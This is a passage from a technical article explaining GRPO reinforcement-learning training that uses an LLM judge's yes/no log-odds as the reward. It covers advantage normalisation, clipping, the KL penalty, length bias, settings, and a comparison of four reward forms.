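The third response becomes less likely despite its high yes-probability. In a group with responses at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, it would have scored highest and become more likely. The group average rises as the policy improves, so an answer that training favoured early on may fall below average later. Other forms of the reward would change the gaps between the same four responses' scores.

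The subtraction in step 3 removes a judge's constant bias towards "Yes". The division in step 4 then cancels any factor that multiplies all the scores, such as the doubling caused by a serving temperature of 0.5.

Although all the tokens in a response share one advantage, their probabilities do not change equally. The push on a sampled token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so a token that already had a 99% probability hardly moves. Most of the change falls on tokens where the policy had likely alternatives. If all four responses begin with the same words, the pushes on those words largely cancel because the advantages in a group add up to zero, and the update acts mainly where the responses diverge.

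### Why no value network is needed

Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, from each margin removes much of the noise from the policy's updates. The policy could learn from raw margins, but in the example above all four are positive, so the update would push up the probability of all four responses. Because probabilities must sum to one, the better responses would still gain at the expense of the others over enough samples, but each update would be very noisy.

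PPO's critic, also called a value network, supplies this baseline separately for every token. According to Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the critic is usually a separate copy of the policy or an extra output layer that shares the policy's weights. A separate copy takes up memory and must be trained. Using the group mean avoids both, because it is calculated from scores the judge has already given.

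Subtracting a baseline $b$ does not bias the update, provided that $b$ does not depend on the response in question. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises a quantity fastest. On average, a constant push on every response cancels out.

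The group mean doesn't quite meet this condition, because it includes the response's own margin. But the difference is only a constant factor:

$$s_i - \bar{s} = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(s_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j\right).$$

With four responses, subtracting the mean of all four scores from a response's score gives exactly three quarters of what subtracting the mean of the other three would give. This has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this identity to show that GRPO without the division by the standard deviation is equivalent to an older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out.

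GRPO has no critic to value each token separately, so if an answer contains four helpful sentences and one harmful one, all five receive the same advantage. The policy can learn which sentence was harmful only through comparison with other responses, over many groups.

### The full objective

The software turns the advantages into a change of weights by maximising this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,t}\Big)\right].$$

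The outer sum runs over the responses in a group, and the inner sum runs over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each response. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and sampled groups.

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the policy's current probability for a token with its probability when the software sampled the response:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

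At the first update after sampling, the two models are the same, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient of $\rho_{i,t}A_i$ is $A_i$ times the gradient of the token's log-probability. The ratio matters once the software makes several updates from one batch, because the responses then come from a slightly older version of the model.

The clipping limits how far those further updates can go. For a token that had a probability of 10% at sampling, with the common choice $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases above 12% if the advantage is positive, and decreases below 8% if it is negative. Wolfe explains that taking the minimum of the two terms makes the clipping work in one direction only. If updates from other responses have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 7%, the gradient still raises it.

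Some runs set a wider clipping limit for token ratios above 1 than below it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* gives limits of 0.2 below and 0.3 above, which lets unlikely but useful tokens gain probability faster. Another variant, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean, so the whole response has one ratio. Lambert explains that the reward applies to the whole response, so the correction should too, and that single-token ratios can become erratic in long responses.

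The last term, $d_{i,t}$, estimates the KL penalty at each token by comparing the policy with the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$d_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

This penalty is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the policy gives a token 50% and the starting model gives it 25%, the penalty is 0.19; with the probabilities swapped, it is 0.31. The simpler estimate, $-\log u$, has the same average over tokens sampled from the policy, but it is noisier because it can be negative for individual tokens. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the judge's score.

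The value of the objective is a poor measure of progress. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so at the first update the reward part of $J$ is zero however good the responses are, although its gradient is not zero. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, the loss stayed near zero while the judge's score rose in all twelve main runs. Developers have to track progress separately, using the mean margin and an independent check.

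### When the scores are nearly equal

Suppose the judge gives four good answers margins of 5.00, 5.02, 5.04 and 5.06, which correspond to yes-probabilities from 99.33% to 99.37%. The standard deviation is only 0.022, so dividing by it produces advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These are almost as large as the advantages in the earlier group, where the yes-probabilities ranged from 60% to 99.9%. Unless all the margins in a group are identical, the squared advantages always add up to $G$.

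Differences of 0.02 can easily arise by accident. If bfloat16 rounding moves one margin to 5.125 while the other three stay at 5.000, the response with the higher margin gets an advantage of 1.73, more than any response in the earlier group. A response that leads an otherwise tied group of $G$ always gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, no matter how small its lead. Larger groups make this worse, since the advantage rises to 2.65 for eight responses and 3.87 for sixteen.

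This problem is smaller with bare verdicts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, shows that when eight rewards of 0 or 1 are not all equal, their standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most 1.51. In the two examples above, the standard deviations of the margins differ by a factor of 110.

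The study also rewarded recommendations by the share of responders who had named an item. When only one list in a group succeeded, it earned the same advantage whether one of the 40 responders had named its item or all 40 had. One run with this reward broke down after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. A run with another model and a length control trained normally, so the breakdown was a worst case.

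*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with a simple model. Each reward is the response's true value plus noise, and the variance of the rewards in a group is roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise. The division gives every group a variance of 1, so the effect of the noise depends on its share of the original variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each margin would account for about 0.2% of the variance in a group as varied as the first example, but 96% in a group whose true margins have a standard deviation of only 0.02.

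Noise can also reverse the direction of an update. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this case for independent, normally distributed errors. If a response's true margin differs from the group's mean by $\Delta$, and the errors have standard deviation $\tau$, the probability that its advantage has the right sign is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{\tau\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\tau = 0.1$, a group of four and a true difference of 0.02, this is 59%, little better than a coin toss. A judge that reads the margin in one forward pass gives almost the same score if asked twice, so its errors are mostly not random from one call to the next. They come from details of wording that affect the score but not the quality, and the policy can learn to produce those details.

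*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with the division, a lower bound on the squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for that prompt. Other things being equal, the bound would be about 12,000 times as high in the second example as in the first.

The division also weakens the KL penalty relative to the margins for these groups. Dividing the margins by $\sigma_s$ while leaving $\beta$ alone changes their balance in the same way as keeping the margins and multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma_s$. In the near-equal group, where the differences in score mean least, the penalty is 110 times weaker relative to the margins than in the varied group.

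Small differences can still be informative, however. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* examined groups in which all four programs failed their tests but some passed more of the individual checks than others. Of two failed programs, the one that passed more checks got the higher score 61.8% of the time. This signal is real but weak, and a reward based on passing all the tests would not have distinguished between these programs.

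An extreme margin causes the opposite problem by shrinking the differences between the other responses' advantages. If three responses have margins of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 and a fourth has −8, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60. The policy learns to avoid responses like the fourth but learns almost nothing about which of the other three was best.

### Changing or removing the division

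The best-known remedy is to leave out the standard deviation and use $s_i - \bar{s}$ as the advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this as part of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It studied maths problems with rewards of 0 or 1, where dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or almost never answers correctly. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a question's weight in large groups is proportional to $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the policy's success rate. A question with a 1% success rate therefore gets about five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate.

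A second option is to divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch. Liu and colleagues note that this is the more usual practice in reinforcement learning. If a batch consists of the two example groups, the three methods give these advantages:

| Margins in the group | Divide by the group's standard deviation | No division | Divide by the batch's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.91, 4.60, 2.20, 0.41 | 1.38, 0.44, −0.54, −1.27 | 3.38, 1.07, −1.33, −3.12 | 1.95, 0.62, −0.77, −1.80 |
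| 5.06, 5.04, 5.02, 5.00 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.03, 0.01, −0.01, −0.03 | 0.017, 0.006, −0.006, −0.017 |

Neither alternative corrects an advantage with the wrong sign. They only keep the mistake small when the margins are close together.

Without the division, the raw scale of the margins matters. A prompt on which the judge gives margins between −10 and 10 has ten times the influence of one with margins between −1 and 1, even if the only difference is that the first has a more obvious answer. Switching to a judge with margins twice as large doubles the weight of the reward against the KL penalty, so $\beta$ needs retuning. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels a constant factor in the overall gradient, but it cannot restore the balance between the reward and the penalty, or between one prompt and another. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation removes a common factor but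 preserves the differences in scale between prompts. It also needs a reasonably large batch. With only two prompts, as in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, each group's advantages would depend heavily on the other prompt.

A third remedy is to filter out groups with little or no variation in reward. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every reward is the same. This helps with bare verdicts but does little for margins, which are rarely identical. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, at most 1.1% of groups had four equal scores when the reward was the logarithm of the yes-probability. A developer using the margin would have to discard groups with a standard deviation below some threshold, such as 0.1. The sampling and judging for those groups are then wasted, and more groups fall below the threshold as the policy's answers become more alike. The filter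 also removes prompts on which all the responses are equally bad, where the policy has the most to learn.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that dividing by the group's standard deviation makes training steadier, because prompts with widely varying rewards can no longer dominate the gradient. The division also gives more weight to groups with little variation, which Lambert points out can include the hardest prompts, where only one or two attempts succeed. When one of eight answers is correct, the division raises its advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. For margins, whether to divide depends on whether small differences between responses reflect quality. A developer can test this before training by scoring the same groups with two wordings of the judge's question and checking whether the close responses stay in the same order.

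The most relevant experiment supports removing the division. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight responses per prompt scored by a conventional reward model, which gives continuous scores like the judge's. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. The responses also became a little more varied. Li and colleagues trained one model for each method, so some of the gain may be chance.

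On maths problems with rewards of 0 or 1, the same team found little effect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on grade-school maths. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO, and the gap was no larger than the difference between the two runs. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, dividing by each group's standard deviation improved the results of a 2-billion-parameter model. None of these comparisons used a judge's margin, but the pattern fits the theory that the division matters most when rewards are continuous and noisy.

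When each prompt has only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between their scores. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that only the sign remains. The higher-scoring response gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, so the extra detail in log-probabilities helps only by making ties less common.

### Response length

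The factor $1/|y_i|$ in the objective averages over the tokens of each response, so every response has the same total weight, and each token in a short response has more weight than each token in a long one. If two responses of 100 and 500 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token in the shorter one gets five times the penalty.

Liu and colleagues identified this as a bias. Among responses with positive advantages, short ones are reinforced more strongly, which favours brevity. When advantages are negative, long responses get a weaker penalty per token, so the policy drifts towards long bad answers. This bias is separate from any tendency the judge may have to score long answers higher.

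Dr. GRPO replaces $|y_i|$ with a constant, such as the maximum length of a response. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. Under both, each token carries the same weight, so the 500-token response has five times the total influence of the 100-token one. Lambert's book treats this as a trade-off, because when lengths differ a developer can give equal weight to responses or to tokens, but not to both.

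Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had stopped improving much. Under Dr. GRPO, their length levelled off, and wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter. Dr. GRPO also drops the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length, but the bias in GRPO's formula would be expected to produce the same pattern.

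A developer can make the two choices separately. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* used the constant length but kept the division by the group's standard deviation. It also excluded responses that hit the 768-token limit from the update, because the judge's score for an unfinished answer would otherwise have applied to every token in it. Lambert describes the alternative of giving unfinished responses a fixed penalty instead of a score.

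### Typical settings and costs

Three studies from 2026 used a range of settings. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) trained chat models to be safer using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability of a yes-or-no answer. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the response was harmful. For other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal.

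| Setting | *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* | Lee, Moon and colleagues | *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Logarithm of the yes-probability | Yes-probability, reversed | Average rating from 0 to 9, weighted by probability |
| Policy size (parameters) | 1.5 billion | 7 and 8 billion | 4 to 8 billion |
| Responses per group | 4 | 8 | 8 |
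| KL weight β | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 300 | Up to 1,200 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Longest response (tokens) | 768 | 512 | 2,048 |

The two runs with high learning rates trained LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged. Training all of a model's weights usually requires a much lower rate. These settings are starting points, since *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* did not test other group sizes or values of $\beta$.

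The table's value of zero for $\beta$ follows a common practice in maths training. Liu and colleagues explain that a KL penalty helps to keep the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate. The penalty is unnecessary for this purpose when a program checks the answers, and dropping it saves the memory and computation used by the starting model. A language-model judge can be wrong about unfamiliar text, so this argument for setting $\beta$ to zero does not apply to it.

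Lee, Moon and colleagues also varied $\beta$ and the learning rate. The policies ended with a median KL divergence of 0.27 to 0.40 per token when $\beta$ was 0.001, and 0.06 when $\beta$ was 0.01 and the learning rate was halved. Their runs kept the division by the group's standard deviation. Early in training on Llama, the rewards in groups with any variation had a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the division multiplied the differences between rewards by about 17. In 70% to 75% of the groups for harmful prompts, all eight rewards were identical, so the judge's scores contributed nothing to the update. These rewards were probably identical because the service returned the same rounded probability for every clear refusal.

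The number of judge calls is the number of prompts times the group size, so going from four responses to eight doubles the judging cost. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* scored 8,000 responses per run. Its GPT-5 Mini variant sampled ten verdicts per response, so it needed 80,000 calls. Lee, Moon and colleagues scored 76,800 responses per run for between $1.60 and $2.20, or two to three cents per thousand. Training took about six hours on one H200 GPU, so the judge was a minor expense.

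A reasoning judge needs a lot of compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the judge ran on 32 A100 GPUs, as many as were used to train the policy. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge.

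## Why use the log difference instead of the probability or the bare verdict?

The margin still separates responses when the yes-probability is close to 0 or 1, and GRPO cancels any bias towards yes or no, or change of scale, that affects all responses to a prompt equally. However, the margin has no upper limit, so the policy can always increase its reward by making the judge more certain of a yes. It is unclear whether the margin trains better chat models than the alternatives. In the only experiment that compared all four rewards below, the logarithm of the yes-probability performed best on maths and programming tasks.

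### Four rewards from one judgement

A single reading of "Yes" and "No" can supply four different rewards: the margin $s$, the logarithm of the yes-probability $\log p$, the yes-probability $p$ itself, and the bare verdict, which is 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 otherwise. None of them ever reverses the order of two responses, although the bare verdict often ties them. They differ in how far apart they place the responses. The slope with respect to $s$ measures this:

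| Reward | Slope in $s$ | At p = 0.001 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Bare verdict | 0, with a jump at $s=0$ | 0 | jump | 0 |

The yes-probability barely changes with the log difference when the judge strongly favors either answer, so it hardly separates very good responses from each other, or very bad ones. The logarithm of the yes-probability separates bad responses about as well as the log difference does, but still hardly separates very good ones. The bare verdict separates two responses only if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

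The table shows how the four rewards affect training by giving each response's advantage under each one. It starts with the earlier group, which has yes-probabilities of 0.999, 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6, and then covers a group of poor responses with the probabilities mirrored.

| Yes-probability | $s$ | $\log p$ | $p$ | Bare verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.38 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0 |
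| 0.9 | −0.54 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.27 | −1.70 | −1.68 | 0 |
| *Poor group:* 0.4 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.68 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.44 | −0.40 | −0.73 | 0 |
| 0.001 | −1.38 | −1.41 | −0.78 | 0 |

In the first group, the margin makes the response at 0.9 less likely, while $p$ and $\log p$ make it slightly more likely. With $p$ and $\log p$, the update mostly makes the worst response less likely and reinforces the best two about equally. In the poor group, $\log p$ has much the same effect as the margin, while $p$ mostly reinforces the single best response.

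The bare verdict gives no training signal in either group, because all four responses get the same reward. Such ties are common. Lee, Moon and colleagues found that 92% of groups for harmful prompts had identical rewards under a bare verdict, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the judge's probability.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) considers a bare verdict sampled from the judge's distribution and calls it a "one-bit degradation" of the yes-probability that discards most of the information about ranking. A response with a yes-probability $p$ of 0.9 gets a 1 in 90% of draws, so the average sampled verdict equals $p$, unlike a verdict set by a fixed threshold. Without the division by the standard deviation, training on sampled verdicts therefore pushes the policy in the same average direction as training on $p$, but with much more noise. In the first group above, all four sampled verdicts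 would be "Yes" 53% of the time.

### Why a constant lean does no harm

Suppose a judge's margins for one prompt are all distorted in the same way, so that the software reads $s_i' = a s_i + b$ instead of $s_i$, with $a$ positive. The group's mean becomes $a\bar{s} + b$ and its standard deviation becomes $a\sigma_s$. The advantage is then

$$A_i' = \frac{(a s_i + b) - (a\bar{s} + b)}{a\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s} = A_i.$$

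Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out this invariance for rewards in general in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* It is especially useful for the margin because it removes the effect of two common faults of judges. Reading the judge at temperature $T$ divides every margin by $T$. A general bias towards "Yes" adds a constant to the "Yes" logit and therefore to every margin.

Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect such leans. The log-odds that a response is good equal the log-odds before anyone has read it plus the logarithm of how much more probable its text is among good responses than among bad ones. The first term depends only on the prompt. If a judge has the wrong expectation about how often answers are good, perhaps because its training data had a different mix, it makes the same error in every margin for that prompt. GRPO removes this error when it subtracts the group's mean.

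The other rewards lack this protection because they bend the margin before GRPO standardises it. Suppose a stricter wording of the question lowers every margin in the first group by 4. The yes-probabilities fall to 0.948, 0.645, 0.142 and 0.027, and the advantages become:

| Original yes-probability | $s$ | $\log p$ | $p$ | Bare verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1.36 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1 |
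| 0.9 | −0.54 | −0.31 | −0.80 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −1.27 | −1.49 | −1.11 | −1 |

The advantages computed from the margin are unchanged. Under $p$, the third response's advantage has dropped from 0.17 to −0.80, so training now discourages a response that it would have reinforced under the old wording. The bare verdict, which was useless under the old wording, is now informative. A developer who uses $p$ or a bare verdict therefore needs a judge whose strictness roughly matches the quality of the policy's responses, and has to keep adjusting that strictness as the policy improves.

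The protection covers only distortions that affect every response to a prompt equally. If the judge adds 1 to the margin of any answer with bullet points, the bonus stays in the advantages and the policy learns to write bullet points. A constant shift in the margins always cancels, but a change of scale, such as a change of temperature, cancels only if the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. The experiments on noisy rewards gave some reason to remove that division.

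If the reward is the average of several rubric criteria's margins, a constant bias towards yes or no on each criterion still cancels, even if the bias differs between criteria. But a criterion whose margins are twice as spread out as the others' gets twice the intended weight, and standardising the total can't correct this.

### The cost of having no ceiling

Raising a response's yes-probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the margin, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. Most people would value the second change far more. Using the yes-probability as the reward would match that preference, since it rises by 0.0009 in the first case and 0.41 in the second.

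There is also a more general argument for $p$. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, the average of $p$ over the policy's responses is the share of good responses, which is sensible to maximise. As *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* explains, the average of $\log p$ can never exceed the logarithm of the average $p$, so training on $\log p$ raises a lower bound on that logarithm.

A policy can have a higher average margin than another but a lower average yes-probability. Consider a policy that writes answers with yes-probabilities of 0.99999 and 0.2 equally often, and another that always writes answers at 0.98. The first has an average yes-probability of only 0.60 but a higher average margin, 5.1 against 3.9, because the large margins on its near-certain answers outweigh the negative margins on the rest. The average of either $p$ or $\log p$ is higher for the second policy.

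GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the effect of the ceiling on $p$, though. Suppose four responses have yes-probabilities of 0.999, 0.9999, 0.99999 and 0.999999. Under $p$, the rewards differ by less than 0.001, but the division still produces advantages of −1.72, 0.42, 0.64 and 0.66. Under the margin, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In both cases the policy still gets full-sized updates, even though the judge is almost certain to approve every answer. If a developer removes the division, the advantages under $p$ shrink to less than 0.001 and training on this prompt practically stops, while the advantages under the margin range from −3.45 to 3.45.

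Judges can be extremely confident in practice. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of long-running agents, read yes-or-no decisions from token probabilities and used the log-odds because the probability of yes, $p$, bunched up near 1. Across 153 judgements for which the exact probability of the losing answer was looked up, the median was $10^{-10}$, or a margin of about 23 towards yes or no. 32-bit floating point rounds a yes-probability that close to 1 to exactly 1, so all such responses would tie on $p$ but could still be ranked by the margin.

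That ranking may not mean much. When the same researchers scored everything twice, the log-odds changed by a median of 0.2 to 0.5 on a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network for each token. On models that run the whole network, the change was about $10^{-8}$. In a group of equally good responses, random changes of 0.2 to 0.5 could determine the entire ranking.

Small differences in the margin can be informative when they reflect a controlled change in the text. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) measured how models judge the moral acceptability of actions. In 59% of its examples, the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1, so shifts in probability were negligible, while shifts in log-odds were still large enough to study. This is a good reason to use log-odds for measurement, but a training reward must meet a stricter standard because training pushes the policy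 toward whatever raises the reward.

Saturation can also harm a reward based on probabilities. Xie and colleagues suggest that it may explain why their two largest probes trained weaker policies than the 1.7B probe, even though the larger probes were slightly more accurate on fixed answers. They did not try the probes' log-odds as the reward, so it is unknown whether a wider spread would have helped or only amplified noise.

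A compromise is to divide the margin by a temperature before applying the logistic function, as Shen, Tu and Wang did on maths problems. With a temperature of 3, the first example group gets advantages of 1.22, 0.61, −0.42 and −1.41, close to those of the margin. The reward cannot exceed 1, so an answer with a "yes" probability of 0.999999 scores only 0.08 more than one with 0.999. However, a constant lean in the judge's margins no longer cancels exactly.

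### What each reward would produce in the long run

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate where training on each reward would end. Suppose training could choose any distribution over the responses to a prompt, and maximises the average reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Define a new distribution by

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

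where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then normalises. For the four rewards, the multipliers are:

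| Reward | Multiplier | Multiplier at 0.999 relative to 0.9, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$ | 111 |
| $\log p$ | $p^{1/\beta}$ | 1.11 |
| $p$ | $e^{p/\beta}$ | 1.10 |
| Bare verdict | $e^{1/\beta}$ for "Yes", 1 for "No" | 1 |

With $\beta = 1$, training on $\log p$ gives the same distribution as sampling responses from the starting model, asking the judge for one random verdict on each, and keeping those that get a "Yes". With the same $\beta$, training on the margin weights each response by the average number of "Yes" verdicts it would get before its first "No", which is 9 for a response with $p = 0.9$ and 999 for one with $p = 0.999$.

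This makes the margin far more sensitive than $\log p$ to a judge's mistakes. For example, the starting model might write an odd response once in 100,000 attempts, and the judge might wrongly give it a yes-probability of 0.999999 while giving every other response 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy for $\log p$ would still write the odd response about once in 90,000 attempts, while the best policy for the margin would write it 53% of the time.

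A developer can reduce this gap by raising $\beta$. The factor of 111 between 0.999 and 0.9 at $\beta = 1$ falls to 1.6 at $\beta = 10$. Because the same $\beta$ has different effects with $\log p$ and with the margin, a fair experiment would tune it separately for each. The margin's multiplier still has no upper limit at any finite $\beta$, whereas the multiplier for $\log p$ never exceeds 1 before normalisation.

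Vojnovic and Yun analysed the stationary policies of GRPO's actual objective, which are the policies that further training would leave unchanged. They found two differences from the calculation above.

One comes from the penalty. GRPO's per-token estimate has the right average value when the policy has just produced the responses, but its gradient is different from that of the KL divergence. The gradient matches the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the policy. This replaces the exponential multiplier with

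$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{1 - x(y)}, \qquad x(y) = \frac{\bar{A}(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\bar{A}]}{\beta},$$

where $\bar{A}(y)$ is the average advantage that $y$ would receive in groups drawn from the final policy. For small $x$, this is close to $e^x$. For bad responses it falls much more slowly. At $x = -10$, the multiplier is 0.09, compared with 0.00005 for the exponential, so a bad response keeps more of its original probability. At the other end, the multiplier grows without limit as $x$ approaches 1. No response in the final policy can therefore have an average advantage more than $\beta$ above the mean.

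The other departure is that dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty, as in the near-equal group earlier. In large groups, $x(y)$ becomes the reward minus its mean, divided by $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final policy's rewards. The penalty therefore keeps weakening as the policy settles on similar responses.

The combined effect is easiest to see with only two possible responses. Standardising their rewards preserves only which one is higher. Suppose the starting model writes a response scored 0.999 and one scored 0.9 equally often. The table compares the first response's final share under the plain KL penalty with its share under Vojnovic and Yun's large-group formula for GRPO. The lower value of $\beta$, 0.04, was the default in Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, when they wrote their paper.

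| Reward | Plain KL, β = 1 | Plain KL, β = 0.04 | GRPO, β = 1 | GRPO, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 99.1% | over 99.99% | 85.4% | 99.96% |
| $\log p$ | 52.6% | 93.1% | 85.4% | 99.96% |
| $p$ | 52.5% | 92.2% | 85.4% | 99.96% |
| Bare verdict | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The forms lead to very different policies under the plain penalty, but the first three lead to the same policy under GRPO. At the default $\beta$, that policy almost always produces the response the judge prefers, even if the preference is slight, so $p$ and $\log p$ lose most of the safety they seem to offer.

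Real prompts allow countless responses, so the spacing of the rewards matters again, as it did for the response at 0.9 in the group of four. The analysis also leaves out clipping, treats a whole response as a single choice, and assumes that training runs until nothing changes, although most runs stop long before that.

GRPO would return to the exponential form if a developer multiplied each penalty term by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampling policy's, which corrects the gradient, and left out the division by the standard deviation. The optimum would then be the plain-KL one, with an effective $\beta$ slightly larger by a factor of $G/(G-1)$. For the margin, this restores both the factor of 111 and the need to choose $\beta$ carefully.

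### The one direct comparison

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (October 2026) tested all four forms before its main runs. As in the main runs, the judge predicted whether it had written each answer itself. Training lasted 374 updates on grade-school maths and on programming, with the same settings for every form. The researchers measured accuracy on about 300 separate problems per subject, halfway through and at the end, and took the better of the two results. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points:

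| Reward | Maths | Programming | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
| $s$ | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| $p$ | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Bare verdict | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

The standard errors of the mean gains are between 1.8 and 2.0 points. They account for the limited number of test problems but not for variation between training runs, since there was only one run per form and subject. In the study's main experiments, repeated runs with $\log p$ had a standard deviation of 1.6 points on maths and 1.8 on programming. If the other forms vary as much, the difference between two mean gains has a standard error of roughly 3 points. $\log p$ then leads the margin by only a little more than one standard error and the bare verdict by about two. The margin and $p$ are level on average, and which of them is ahead depends on the subject.

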